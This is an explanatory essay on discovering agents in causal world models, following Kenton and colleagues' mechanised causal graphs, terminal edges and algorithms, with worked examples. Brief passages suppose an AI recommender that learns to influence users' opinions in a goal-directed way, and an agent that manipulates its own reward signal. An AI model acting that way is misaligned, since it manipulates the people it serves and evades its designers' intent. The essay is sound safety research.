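# Discovering agents in a world model through interventions on mechanisms

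## What does it mean to find an agent inside a world model?

An agent is a system that acts in order to bring something about. People and animals are the standard examples, and economists also treat firms as agents. In a textbook, the author names the agents at the start, states what each of them wants, and works out what they will do. Agent discovery starts instead with a description of part of the world in which no agents are labelled, such as an engineer's diagram or the internal model that an AI system has learned from data. The task is to work out which parts, if any, count as agents, and what they are trying to achieve.

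One way to find an agent is to change what a system's actions lead to and watch whether the system acts differently. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave this idea its first formal causal treatment in *Discovering Agents*. Most of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and their motive was safety. Researchers already used causal diagrams with agents in them to analyse AI systems, but they often assumed the diagram was correct, and a wrong diagram can lead to a wrong safety analysis.

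Kenton and colleagues start with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and a firm that sets its product's price to maximize profit. Judged only by results, the rock is optimal for stopping water, just as the firm's price is optimal for earning profit. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would run past it. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably charge a different price. The firm chose its price for the effect on profit, whereas the rock's size never had anything to do with the pipe.

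On this account, an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for acting) if its actions affected the world differently. The firm has to find out about the change in its customers, because otherwise it would leave its price alone and look just like the rock in that experiment.

The definition has precursors. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for understanding a system's behaviour as an attempt to optimise some objective, and an agent is a system for which this is useful. Cyberneticists such as Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby looked for behaviour that adapts to achieve an objective. In decision theory, an agent is whatever selects a policy to optimise an objective. Kenton and colleagues regard their definition as fully consistent with that, except that theirs doesn't require anyone to know in advance who is deciding or what they want.

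A rival formal definition helps show why the experiment is needed. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed that a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described much more briefly using an objective function. Kenton and colleagues object that this depends only on what the system actually does, so the rock may well count as an agent. They also point out that if a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short to compress. The experiment still works on such a system because the choice can flip when the world changes.

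### World models and ontologies

A *world model* is a representation used to predict what happens and what would happen under different actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that there is no universally accepted definition and that people now apply the term to video generators with no explicit notion of action. That looser usage doesn't help with the rock and the firm, where everything depends on actions and their effects.

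Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, give a strict version. They begin with an *interface*, which is a list of probabilities: for each sequence of actions, how likely is each sequence of outcomes? A world model adds hidden states $s_t$ that link the two. Once the current state and action are known, the rest of the past makes no further difference to the next outcome,

$$p(y_t \mid s_{:t}, a_{:t}, y_{:t-1}) = p(y_t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

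where $a$ stands for actions and $y$ for outcomes. A second condition keeps future actions from affecting earlier states.

Many different world models generate the same interface. The title of Rosas and colleagues' paper makes this point by alluding to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat. If a computer feeds the brain the right signals, the brain may have no way to tell that it is in a vat. In an extreme case, a world model's state is the complete record of all past actions and outcomes. Rosas and colleagues show that a model with this state can always generate the interface. But nobody would recognise anything in such a record as a rock or a firm, so predicting well does not by itself determine what a model's states represent.

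A world model's *ontology* is the set of states, objects and variables it uses to describe the world. The ontology matters for values because a *utility function* assigns each state a number for how desirable it is. If the ontology is $O_0$, the utility function is a map $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$. If the agent later adopts a better ontology $O_1$, then $U$ may not be defined for the states the agent now believes in.

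de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, illustrates this with an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function takes the movement of atoms as its input. Then the agent switches to quantum physics. Atoms are not fundamental in the new ontology, and it may contain no reference to them whatsoever. Notice that the utility function hasn't started giving bad answers. It gives no answer, because its input has gone, and until someone repairs it the agent cannot make plans towards its goal.

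De Blanc prefers to repair the utility function with a map that translates new states into old ones. It would be easier to define utility over the agent's own sensory inputs, since those stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and an input signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

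### Seeing a value and setting it

To say precisely what it means to change the world and watch a system respond, researchers use causal models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces them with a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, gas level and flame each range from 0 (off) to 3 (high). The variables for whether the gas is connected, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill are each 0 (no) or 1 (yes). How well the meat is cooked ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The equations relating these variables are *structural equations*, each with an effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. The *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so Gas level and Igniter both point to Flame. The graph contains less information than the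 equations because it shows which variables depend on which, but not how.

An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose everything is on and the knob is at 3, so the meat comes out well done. Somebody then forces the flame to low, regardless of the gas level. We represent this by replacing the equation for Flame with Flame = 1. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3 because the effects of an intervention travel only in the direction of the arrows. A *soft intervention* replaces an equation with a different equation instead of a constant. For example, making customers more price-sensitive changes how sales depend on price.

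Real models also have random influences from outside, so their equations yield probabilities. The probability of $y$ can then depend on whether one observes $x$ or makes $x$ happen. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first probability as $P(y \mid x)$ and the second as $P(y \mid do(x))$.

The same encyclopedia entry gives an example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days but can't tell when. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on migraines, but on days when Cheryl eats one the chance of a migraine is about 0.65, because eating a banana is a sign of the deficiency. If she instead decides whether to eat a banana regardless of her potassium, she learns nothing about the deficiency from her choice, and the chance of a migraine is 0.26 either way.

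Suppose a banana is worth 1 unit to her and a migraine costs 20. With the probabilities for seeing, eating the banana has an expected utility of about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she should abstain. With those for setting, the figures are −4.2 and −5.2, so she should eat it. Her preferences are the same in both calculations. (Some philosophers defend the calculation with observed probabilities. Their reply is that if Cheryl knows she is intervening, she will no longer believe that her potassium level affects what she eats, and then the two calculations agree.)

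Pearl adds a third level to seeing and doing, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls "imagining". Questions at this level ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, given what actually happened. The procedures that Kenton and colleagues give for finding agents need only the results of interventions, such as widening the pipe and observing what happens. This is true even though the definition of an agent may seem to belong on the third level, since it refers to what a system *would* do.

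### When two models count as the same

If an agent replaces its world model, the differences that matter between the old and new models depend on which questions we want to have the same answers under both.

Two models are *observationally equivalent* if they give the same probabilities for everything that can be observed without intervening. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give an example with two normally distributed quantities, $X$ and $Y$. A model in which $X$ affects $Y$ can produce the same joint distribution as one in which each affects the other. Similarly, while the market stays the same, a firm that has worked out its best price has the same sales records as a machine set to always charge that price.

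Two models are *interventionally equivalent* if they also give the same probabilities under every intervention in a stated set. Bongers and colleagues use a simple pair of models to show that such models can still differ about what would have happened on a particular occasion. An everyday example is a lamp that has a switch and shows red or green. In one model, a hidden coin toss alone determines the colour. In the other, the lamp shows the coin's colour when the switch is up and the opposite colour when it is down. The lamp is red half the time in both models, however the switch is set, so no intervention on the switch or the lamp can tell them apart. But if the lamp was red with the switch down, then with the switch up it would still have been red in the first model and green in the second. Claims about choice often have this form ("she could have refused"), so it may matter later that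 interventional equivalence does not settle them.

Interventional equivalence is strictly stronger than observational equivalence, because doing nothing counts as one of the interventions. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proves that, where there are no hidden common causes, two models with the same causal graph and the same observed probabilities are interventionally equivalent. But observation alone often fails to reveal the graph. Suppose there are three variables $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ are correlated but become independent once $Y$ is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the graphs that fit: $X \to Y \to Z$, the same chain with both arrows reversed, and $X \leftarrow Y \to Z$. In general, choosing between them requires an intervention or some extra assumption.

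Whether two systems are interventionally equivalent depends on the "stated set" of interventions in the definition. If the only permitted interventions leave customers and costs alone, the firm and the stamped machine are interventionally equivalent too. If the set includes interventions that change how customers respond, they are no longer equivalent.

The last concept comes from the study of prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two pasts in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for the whole future. Each group is a *minimal predictive state*. A series of fair coin tosses has one such state, since no past helps predict the next toss, while a series that strictly alternates between heads and tails has two. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that these states are the unique smallest summary of the past that predicts as well as the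 whole past does.

This makes minimal predictive states a natural candidate for what a new world model should preserve. Shalizi and Crutchfield call them "causal states", but they mean causation only in David Hume's very weak sense, in which causes are events that other events regularly follow. In that sense, Cheryl's bananas nearly count as a cause of her migraines.

A model's minimal states also depend on which futures they have to predict. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, construct an environment with one hidden bit and two actions. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss and the other holds it, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. An agent that can hold the bit for any length of time can keep collecting readings, so it could reach infinitely many degrees of confidence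 about the bit, each with its own predictions. A model that covers all possible sequences of actions therefore needs infinitely many minimal states. If the environment is connected to a controller that always resets after at most two holds, five states are enough to predict what the pair does, but the five-state model can't predict what would happen after ten holds.

Baltieri and colleagues apply the same construction to the agent's side and get a minimal model of how an agent would act given any possible sequence of observations. This is closer to what we need to discover agents, but it only describes a fixed policy. The question about the rock and the firm was whether the policy would have been different if actions had had different effects, and even a complete description of one policy doesn't answer this.

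### From finding agents to valuing them

De Blanc's agent lost its goal because the goal referred to atoms. Many human values refer to agents instead, such as the belief that people should be free to choose, or that nobody should do certain things to them without their consent. A future world model may have no variable called a person, just as a quantum ontology need not include atoms. But the firm is an agent because of a pattern in how one thing responds when another changes, not because of its material, and that pattern could in principle reappear in quite different variables. Kenton and colleagues record such patterns in *mechanised causal graphs*, which show how a system's rules respond to interventions on one another.

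So there is some hope that agents are easier to find again after an ontology shift than temperatures are. It is less clear whether values about agents would keep their meaning, even if the new world model keeps the facts that identify those agents. Someone who cares about a friend's freedom to choose cares about more than whether some part of the world adapts to the consequences of its actions. A firm also adapts in this way.

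## How does a mechanised causal graph identify an agent?

Kenton and colleagues explain mechanised causal graphs with an example about a mouse. The mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. One of the outer squares contains cheese, usually the right one. The floor is icy, so the mouse sometimes slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. Three variables describe a single run:

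- $D$ is the mouse's decision to go left or right.
- $X$ is the square where it ends up.
- $U$ is its utility, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

The decision affects the position, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, so the causal graph is $D \to X \to U$.

The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$, and the cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right square and find the cheese there, or it can slip to the left on one of the rare occasions when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of getting the cheese is therefore

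$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30$. So a mouse that wants cheese should go right. The table shows how these figures change if the cheese is usually on the left ($q = 0.1$), if the ice gets much more slippery ($p = 0.25$), or both.

| $p$ | $q$ | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best decision |
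|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

With $p = 0.25$, the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, so its best way to reach the right-hand square is to choose left. In the last row, the two changes cancel out.

Going right beats going left by $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, so right is best when $p$ and $q$ are both above one half or both below it. If either is one half, the decision makes no difference. Many changes to the ice don't change which decision is best. If $p$ falls from 0.75 to 0.6, the mouse gets less cheese (its chance drops to 0.58), but right is still the better choice. An experimenter who tried only this change would see no response, even from a mouse that is very good at getting cheese.

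### Variables for the rules

The graph $D \to X \to U$ doesn't show this switching. A spring-loaded toy that always jumps to the right would have the same graph, and on the original floor it would also land on the cheese 70% of the time.

A mechanised causal graph represents the difference by adding a variable for each rule. The mouse's decision rule is $\tilde D$, the slipperiness of the floor is $\tilde X$, and the rule for where the cheese tends to be is $\tilde U$. Changing $p$ is an intervention on $\tilde X$, and changing $q$ is an intervention on $\tilde U$. This mouse gets no information before it moves, so its decision rule is a direction, or a probability of going each way. If it could smell the cheese, the rule would give a direction for each smell.

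More generally, a *mechanised structural causal model* is a structural causal model whose variables are divided into object-level variables and mechanism variables. Object-level variables, such as $D$, $X$ and $U$, describe what happens on one occasion. Each has exactly one mechanism variable among its direct causes, which specifies how it depends on its object-level causes. For example, the value of $\tilde X$ might be "the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75", which determines how $X$ depends on $D$. Arrows can also run from one mechanism to another. The mouse's decision rule depends on how slippery the floor is and where the cheese tends to be, so the graph has the arrows $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$.

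Arrows between mechanisms violate a common assumption in machine learning, that changing one causal mechanism leaves all the others unchanged. The assumption works well for physical laws. For example, some countries are more mountainous than others, but the law relating altitude to temperature is the same in all of them. Similarly, moving the cheese in the mouse's world doesn't make the floor more slippery, but it does change the mouse's decision rule.

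Arrows between mechanisms may form a loop, although object-level arrows may not. Loops arise when two agents respond to each other. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) gives the example of a worker, either hard-working or lazy, who can go to university before applying for a job at a firm. The firm's automated hiring system has data on whether the worker has a degree, but not on whether they are hard-working. The worker decides first and the firm second, so there is no loop at the object level. But the worker's best rule for whether to study depends on the firm's hiring rule, and the firm's best hiring rule depends on which workers study, so the arrows between the two decision rules run in both directions.

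A loop like this can have several solutions. In one equilibrium of the job market, every worker goes to university and the firm hires graduates, while in another, no worker goes and the firm hires people without degrees. Hammond and colleagues allow this, so a question about their model can have several answers. Kenton and colleagues instead assume a unique solution, both in the original model and after any intervention.

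### Changes that the mouse can respond to

Someone could intervene on the mouse's position by picking it up and moving it, but it is less obvious how to intervene on a rule in a way that lets the mouse respond. Kenton and colleagues make this concrete by supposing that the mouse faces the same three squares repeatedly and can learn only from previous episodes.

A mechanism intervention is then a change that applies in every episode. If the experimenters make the floor so icy that $p = 0.25$ from now on, the mouse will keep ending up on the wrong side until it learns to set off to the left. To find out what its decision rule is, they watch a large number of episodes after the learning has settled down. (For complete precision they would need infinitely many.)

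An object-level intervention is a change to one episode, made after learning has settled. Suppose the experimenters ice the floor in the same way but only once. The mouse has had no chance to learn about the ice and goes right as usual, so its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If the same ice is there in every episode, the mouse adapts and its chance is eventually 0.70. People usually don't need repeated episodes to adapt, because the experimenters can tell them what has changed.

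When Kenton and colleagues presented their work in a forum post, a reader objected that the definition is easy to apply only after someone has sorted the variables into object-level and mechanism variables. In a physical system, it may be unclear what counts as a policy, for example whether a spinal reflex does. Tom Everitt, a co-author, agreed that the method relies on this division but replied that the division arises naturally when a game is repeated.

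The derivation that Everitt had in mind uses a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and receives a payout. Consider just two rounds:

1. The rule for payouts in round 1 affects the payout in round 1. The program learns from this payout, so the payout affects the program's policy in round 2.
2. Leave the choice and the payout of round 1 out of the graph. The path that ran through the payout becomes a direct arrow from the payout rule of round 1 to the policy of round 2.
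3. Merge the payout rules of the two rounds into one variable, and do the same with the policies. Intervening on a merged variable means changing it in both rounds, while observing it means looking at round 2.

The result is an arrow from the payout rule to the policy. This also explains why the arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ in the mouse's graph runs in the opposite direction from $D \to X \to U$. The payouts that shape a policy come from earlier rounds, so nothing travels backwards in time. I think the reply answers only part of the objection, though, since somebody still has to choose the object-level variables of the repeated game.

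Mechanism interventions correspond to what Hammond and colleagues call *pre-policy* interventions, which agents know about before they choose their policies. Object-level interventions correspond to *post-policy* interventions, which come after the agents have chosen. The job market example shows how much this distinction can matter. A worker gains 5 from getting a job and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Half of all workers are hard-working.

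Suppose that in equilibrium the firm rejects graduates and hires everyone else, so no worker has any reason to study. If somebody forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the worker gets no job and loses 1.5 on average from studying, so their expected utility is −1.5. If the firm instead knows before it chooses a hiring rule that every worker will have to go, it can't use a degree to infer who is hard-working. Hiring a random worker gains the firm 0.5 on average and rejecting one loses it 0.5, so it hires everybody, and the worker's expected utility is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Hammond and colleagues' own pre-policy example is a lottery that sends half of the workers to university. The firm again hires everybody, and the worker's expected utility is 4.25.

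Hammond and colleagues stress that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what the agents know when they make their decisions, not in the order of play. The same change can therefore be pre-policy for one agent and post-policy for another. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to cover this by giving each agent a separate set of visible interventions. In one example, Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma in which they get one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that prisoner gets five years and the other goes free. The designer of the game then lets both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. Cooperating can now be a best response for her, while Bob still defects. If Alice chooses at random, this more lenient rule raises the expected total from 4 years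 in prison to 4.5.

Like a firm that hasn't heard about a change in its customers, Bob could pass for a machine that always does the same thing.

### Goals and means

The mouse adapts to how slippery the floor is and to where the cheese tends to be. But intuitively, it wants the cheese and cares about its own position only as a way of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues detect this difference by disconnecting variables from one another and checking whether the mouse still adapts.

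They do this with a *structural mechanism intervention*, which changes the mechanism of a variable $V$ so that $V$ no longer depends on its object-level causes. If $\mathrm{Pa}^V$ stands for those causes and $\tilde v$ for the new mechanism, then

$$\Pr(V \mid \mathrm{Pa}^V, do(\tilde V = \tilde v)) = \Pr(V \mid do(\tilde V = \tilde v)).$$

For example, the experimenters could toss a coin in every episode and give the mouse cheese if the coin lands heads, wherever the mouse ends up. This changes a mechanism, so the mouse can learn about it.

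An arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ between two mechanisms is a *terminal edge* if it meets two conditions:

1. $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ after a structural mechanism intervention has disconnected $W$ from everything that $W$ directly affects.
2. $\tilde V$ no longer responds to $\tilde W$ once such interventions have disconnected $V$ from everything that $V$ directly affects.

To establish that $W$ matters for its own sake, the first condition requires the response to persist under at least one way of disconnecting $W$. To establish that $V$ responds because of its effects, the second requires the response to disappear under every way of disconnecting $V$.

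The arrow from the slipperiness of the floor, $\tilde X \to \tilde D$, isn't terminal because it fails the first condition. The mouse's position directly affects only whether it gets the cheese, and the coin toss removes that effect. The chance of cheese is now 0.5 whichever way the mouse goes, even if $p$ changes from 0.75 to 0.25. The mouse therefore no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position is only a means to getting the cheese.

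The edge from the cheese, $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, meets the first condition. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to disconnect, and we already know that the mouse switches direction when $q$ changes from 0.9 to 0.1. To check the second condition, we have to disconnect the mouse's decision from its position, for example with a conveyor belt that takes the mouse to the right square with probability 0.8, whatever it decides. When $q$ changes from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse's chance of getting the cheese falls from 0.74 to 0.26, but deciding to go left wouldn't raise it, so the mouse doesn't adapt. This assumes that agents don't change their decision rules for no reason. Both conditions hold, so the edge is terminal.

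The second condition is needed because some systems respond to changes without trying to achieve anything. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed recommender system that chooses posts to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Developers would often fit such a model to past clicks. If people began to react to posts differently, the data would change, and so would the rule that produces the predictions. The predicted number of clicks has no further effects in the graph, so the rule still responds when the prediction is disconnected from its effects. The arrow therefore fails the second condition. Without that condition, the method would classify the prediction as a decision.

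### Finding the arrows by experiment

So far we have drawn the mouse's graph by thinking about what a sensible mouse would do. Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 1 draws it from the results of interventions. To test for an arrow from $W$ to $V$, it goes through the following steps:

1. Intervene to fix every variable except $V$.
2. Change the value of $W$ and keep all the other fixed variables as they are.
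3. If the probabilities for $V$ change, draw an arrow from $W$ to $V$. If not, try again with other values, and leave the arrow out only if no combination of values makes a difference.

The mouse's graph has six variables and therefore 30 possible arrows, of which the algorithm finds seven. Two are the object-level arrows $D \to X$ and $X \to U$, three connect each mechanism to its own variable, and the other two are $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$.

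Fixing all the other variables removes indirect effects. The mouse's decision rule affects where it ends up only through its decision. Once the experimenters fix the decision, the rule makes no difference to the position, so there is no arrow $\tilde D \to X$. In the job market, a firm that lost more money on lazy employees might hire differently, and workers might then change their minds about university. But if the hiring rule is fixed, the firm's payoffs don't affect the worker's best choice, so Hammond and colleagues leave out the arrow from the firm's payoffs to the worker's decision rule. Fixing everything else also stops effects from travelling round a loop, so the test works even when mechanisms respond to one another.

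The experimenters need to try many combinations of values. If they happened to fix $p$ at 0.5, the mouse would be equally likely to end up on either side, so moving the cheese would never change its decision. They would wrongly conclude that the mouse didn't care about cheese.

After finding the arrows, the algorithm checks that they fit the definition of a mechanised model. If they don't, for example because an arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism, it stops and reports an error. If they fit, it tests each arrow between mechanisms against the two conditions for a terminal edge, again with all the other mechanisms fixed.

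This method takes many experiments. When a reader asked how the algorithm scales, Kenton and colleagues roughly estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. That is right for the number of possible arrows, but the algorithm as written may also have to go through every combination of the other variables' values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Their paper notes that more efficient methods exist, though they usually require extra assumptions. Everitt wrote in the same discussion that the main value of the work is conceptual. Even if nobody can list all the agents in their surroundings this way, it helps to know what experiment would settle the question in principle.

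The arrows that Algorithm 1 draws show whether a system adapts, but not how quickly or how well. A mouse that needs ten episodes to learn about the ice has the same graph as one that needs ten thousand, provided that the experimenters wait long enough. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, point out that a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts by making mechanism interventions at different timescales, and how well it adapts by comparing its performance with and without the intervention.

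### From arrows to agents

Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. It takes the mechanised causal graph and converts it into a *game graph*, whose variables have labels as decisions, utilities or chance events:

1. For each terminal edge $\tilde W \to \tilde V$, label $V$ as a decision and $W$ as a utility.
2. Label all the remaining object-level variables as chance events.
3. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges links their mechanisms, whichever way the edges point.
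4. Keep the object-level arrows and discard the mechanisms.

The mouse's graph has a single terminal edge, $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. So $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility, $X$ is a chance event, and there is one agent, which makes the decision $D$ to get $U$. The algorithm identifies all this without needing as input that the system contains a mouse or that mice like cheese.

The job market graph would have two terminal edges, one from the worker's payoffs to the worker's decision rule and one from the firm's payoffs to its hiring rule. The edges between the two decision rules are not terminal, because the worker and the firm each care about the other's rule only for its effect on their own payoff. No chain of terminal edges links the two pairs, so the algorithm would report two agents. Whether its answers are correct in general depends on assumptions about the agents and the available interventions.

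A game graph can contain less information than the mechanised graph it came from. In the recommender system, the rule for predicted clicks responds to how posts influence people's opinions, and the system's decision rule responds to the rule for predicted clicks. The system therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, and Kenton and colleagues interpret this as influencing people in a goal-directed way. Everitt and others had earlier analysed only the game graph, which doesn't show this path, and concluded that the design was safe. That conclusion may still hold if the developers obtain the user model in some other way. The game graph is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

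In a causal chain $X \to Y \to Z$ with no agent, Algorithm 1 finds the two object-level arrows and an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. It finds no arrows between mechanisms, because no mechanism responds when another changes. Algorithm 2 therefore has no terminal edges to use, so it labels every variable as a chance variable and returns the chain unchanged.

The spring-loaded toy is a chain of this kind. If we move the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, the mouse learns to go left and still gets the cheese 70% of the time. The toy keeps jumping right, and its success rate falls to 30%.

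## When is the method guaranteed to work, and how does it fail?

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms give the right answer under five assumptions. To define the right answer, they suppose that the system has a true game graph, which shows which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which agent each belongs to. The experimenters see none of these labels, only the results of interventions. According to Theorem 1, Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 recovers the true graph exactly if:

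1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, and no group contains two agents.
2. Whatever mechanism interventions the experimenters make, every agent responds with a decision rule that maximizes its expected utility.
3. If several rules are equally good, the agent picks among them by a fixed order of preference.
4. Terminal edges point only into the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenters can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

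We can check for connected groups by drawing an arrow from each decision to each of the same agent's utilities that it can affect without going through another of that agent's utilities. If a firm sells umbrellas in one country and ice cream in another, and neither price affects the other product's profit, the resulting graph has two disconnected parts, so the method would report two agents. Kenton and colleagues argue that no experiment could distinguish this firm from two separate firms, because it can think about each price independently.

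The assumption that the agent maximizes utility is demanding, because the agent's rule must be best in every situation, including ones that never arise. If a mouse can smell the cheese and the cheese is always on the right, the mouse must still have the best response to smelling it on the left. The agent must also respond to tiny differences in expected utility. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.51, going right gives the mouse only a 0.0004 higher chance of getting the cheese than going left, yet the mouse must switch sides if $p$ drops to 0.49.

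Maximizing utility would also mean little if any utility function were allowed. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that every variable maximizes a constant utility, so even a rock would count as an agent. The paper calls an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Algorithm 1 has a similar safeguard, since it draws no arrow into a rule that never responds to changes in other mechanisms.

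The fixed order for ties rules out changes of behaviour without a motive. Suppose a mouse heads for the cheese out of habit, even on the conveyor belt that takes it to the same square whatever it does. Its decision rule still responds to where the cheese is, even though its decision has no effect. The arrow therefore fails the second condition for a terminal edge, and the method would miss a mouse that is otherwise very good at getting cheese.

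### Why the algorithms find every decision

The proof that Algorithm 2 finds every decision describes an experiment that would reveal it:

1. Choose a path from the decision $D$ to one of the agent's utilities $U$ that avoids its other utilities. Make each variable on the path copy the one before it, and make everything else ignore $D$. For the mouse, this means that the floor never slips and the cheese is always on the right. The mouse goes right.
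2. Invert the last function on the path, so that the cheese is always on the left. The mouse now goes left, so $\tilde D$ responds to $\tilde U$. If $U$ had further effects, the experimenters could remove them first, and the agent would still switch because it wants $U$ for its own sake.
3. Cut the effects of $D$, so that the mouse's position no longer depends on its decision. All its decision rules are now equally good, wherever the cheese is. The mouse sticks to the one that comes first in its order of preference, so $\tilde D$ stops responding to $\tilde U$.

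The edge $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ is therefore terminal, and Algorithm 2 labels $D$ as a decision and $U$ as a utility. A variable that isn't a utility can't get the utility label. Once the experimenters have cut its effects and fixed all the other mechanisms, changing its rule doesn't affect any agent's expected utility, so no agent has a reason to respond.

The proof that nothing else gets the decision label is much shorter, because the fourth assumption more or less states the conclusion.

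If the method doesn't have to rule out false positives, much weaker conditions are enough to find a given decision. The graph must include the agent's utility or a variable on the path to it, and this variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenters also need an intervention that changes which policy is best, and they must carry it out in a way the agent can respond to. These conditions don't require the agent to be perfectly rational or the experimenters to control everything.

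Water dividing at a fork in a pipe seems to produce a false positive. If somebody narrows the left branch further down, less water enters it at the fork, so the rule for how the water divides responds to a change downstream. If somebody instead disconnects the left outlet from the fork and supplies it from a separate tap, changes at the outlet no longer affect how the water divides. Both conditions for a terminal edge hold, so the method would treat the fork as a decision made for the sake of the flow at the outlet. The graph is arguably a bad one because it leaves out the pressure that travels back up the pipe, but an experimenter who doesn't already know what kind of system this is may not notice the omission. The fourth assumption excludes such cases but doesn't provide a way to recognize them.

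### Translating between the two kinds of graph

Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction from Algorithm 2, deriving the mechanised causal graph from a game graph without any experiments. It uses *strategic relevance*, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced in 2003. A rule is strategically relevant to a decision if changing the rule can change the best way to make the decision.

Koller and Milch found a way to read this off the graph. Suppose you know what an agent sees when it decides, and also what it does. If learning the rule for another variable $V$ could still tell you something about the utilities that the decision affects, then that rule is relevant. Formally, we give $V$ an extra cause $\hat V$ and check whether

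$$\hat V \not\perp U^D \mid \mathrm{Pa}^D, D,$$

where $U^D$ stands for the agent's utilities downstream of $D$, and $\not\perp$ means that the graph allows the two sides to be correlated given what stands after the bar. For example, even if you know that the mouse chose right, you can predict better whether it gets the cheese if you also know how slippery the floor is. The slipperiness is therefore relevant.

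The job market provides a less obvious example. The firm can't see whether an applicant is hard-working, so the proportion of hard workers in the population is relevant to its hiring rule. Workers know their own temperament, so for a given hiring rule the proportion isn't relevant to them. Hammond and colleagues show that it becomes relevant if we require only that a worker's rule be best on average. If nobody is lazy, any instruction for lazy workers is as good as any other, so more rules count as best than when some workers are lazy.

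Algorithm 3 draws an arrow into each decision rule from every mechanism that is relevant to it. The arrow is terminal if it comes from one of the agent's utilities and the decision can affect that utility along a path that doesn't pass through another of the agent's utilities.

By Theorem 2, applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 to a game graph that meets the five assumptions returns the original graph. Theorem 3 covers the round trip that starts from a mechanised graph. It also requires that any mechanism that responds to other mechanisms have at least one terminal edge pointing into it. The recommender system that learned to predict clicks from past data doesn't meet this condition, so Algorithm 3 can't restore the arrow into the system's rule for predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can trust an analysis of incentives based on the game graph only if no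 arrows point into the mechanisms of non-decisions.

### How many experiments the mouse needs

Suppose the experimenters use only deterministic settings, as in the proof. The floor can then work in four ways: the mouse ends up on the side it chose, on the opposite side, always on the left or always on the right. There are also four rules for the cheese: the mouse can find it only on the right, only on the left, on both sides or on neither. The decision rule, the decision, the position and the utility each have two settings.

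To find the arrows into one variable, Algorithm 1 sets the other five to every possible combination of values. There are $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 \times 4 = 128$ combinations when that variable is the decision, the position, the utility or the decision rule, and 64 when it is the mechanism of the floor or of the cheese, for a total of 640 across all six variables. Stopping early doesn't reduce this total, because every variable has at least one missing arrow, and the algorithm can rule out an arrow only by trying every combination.

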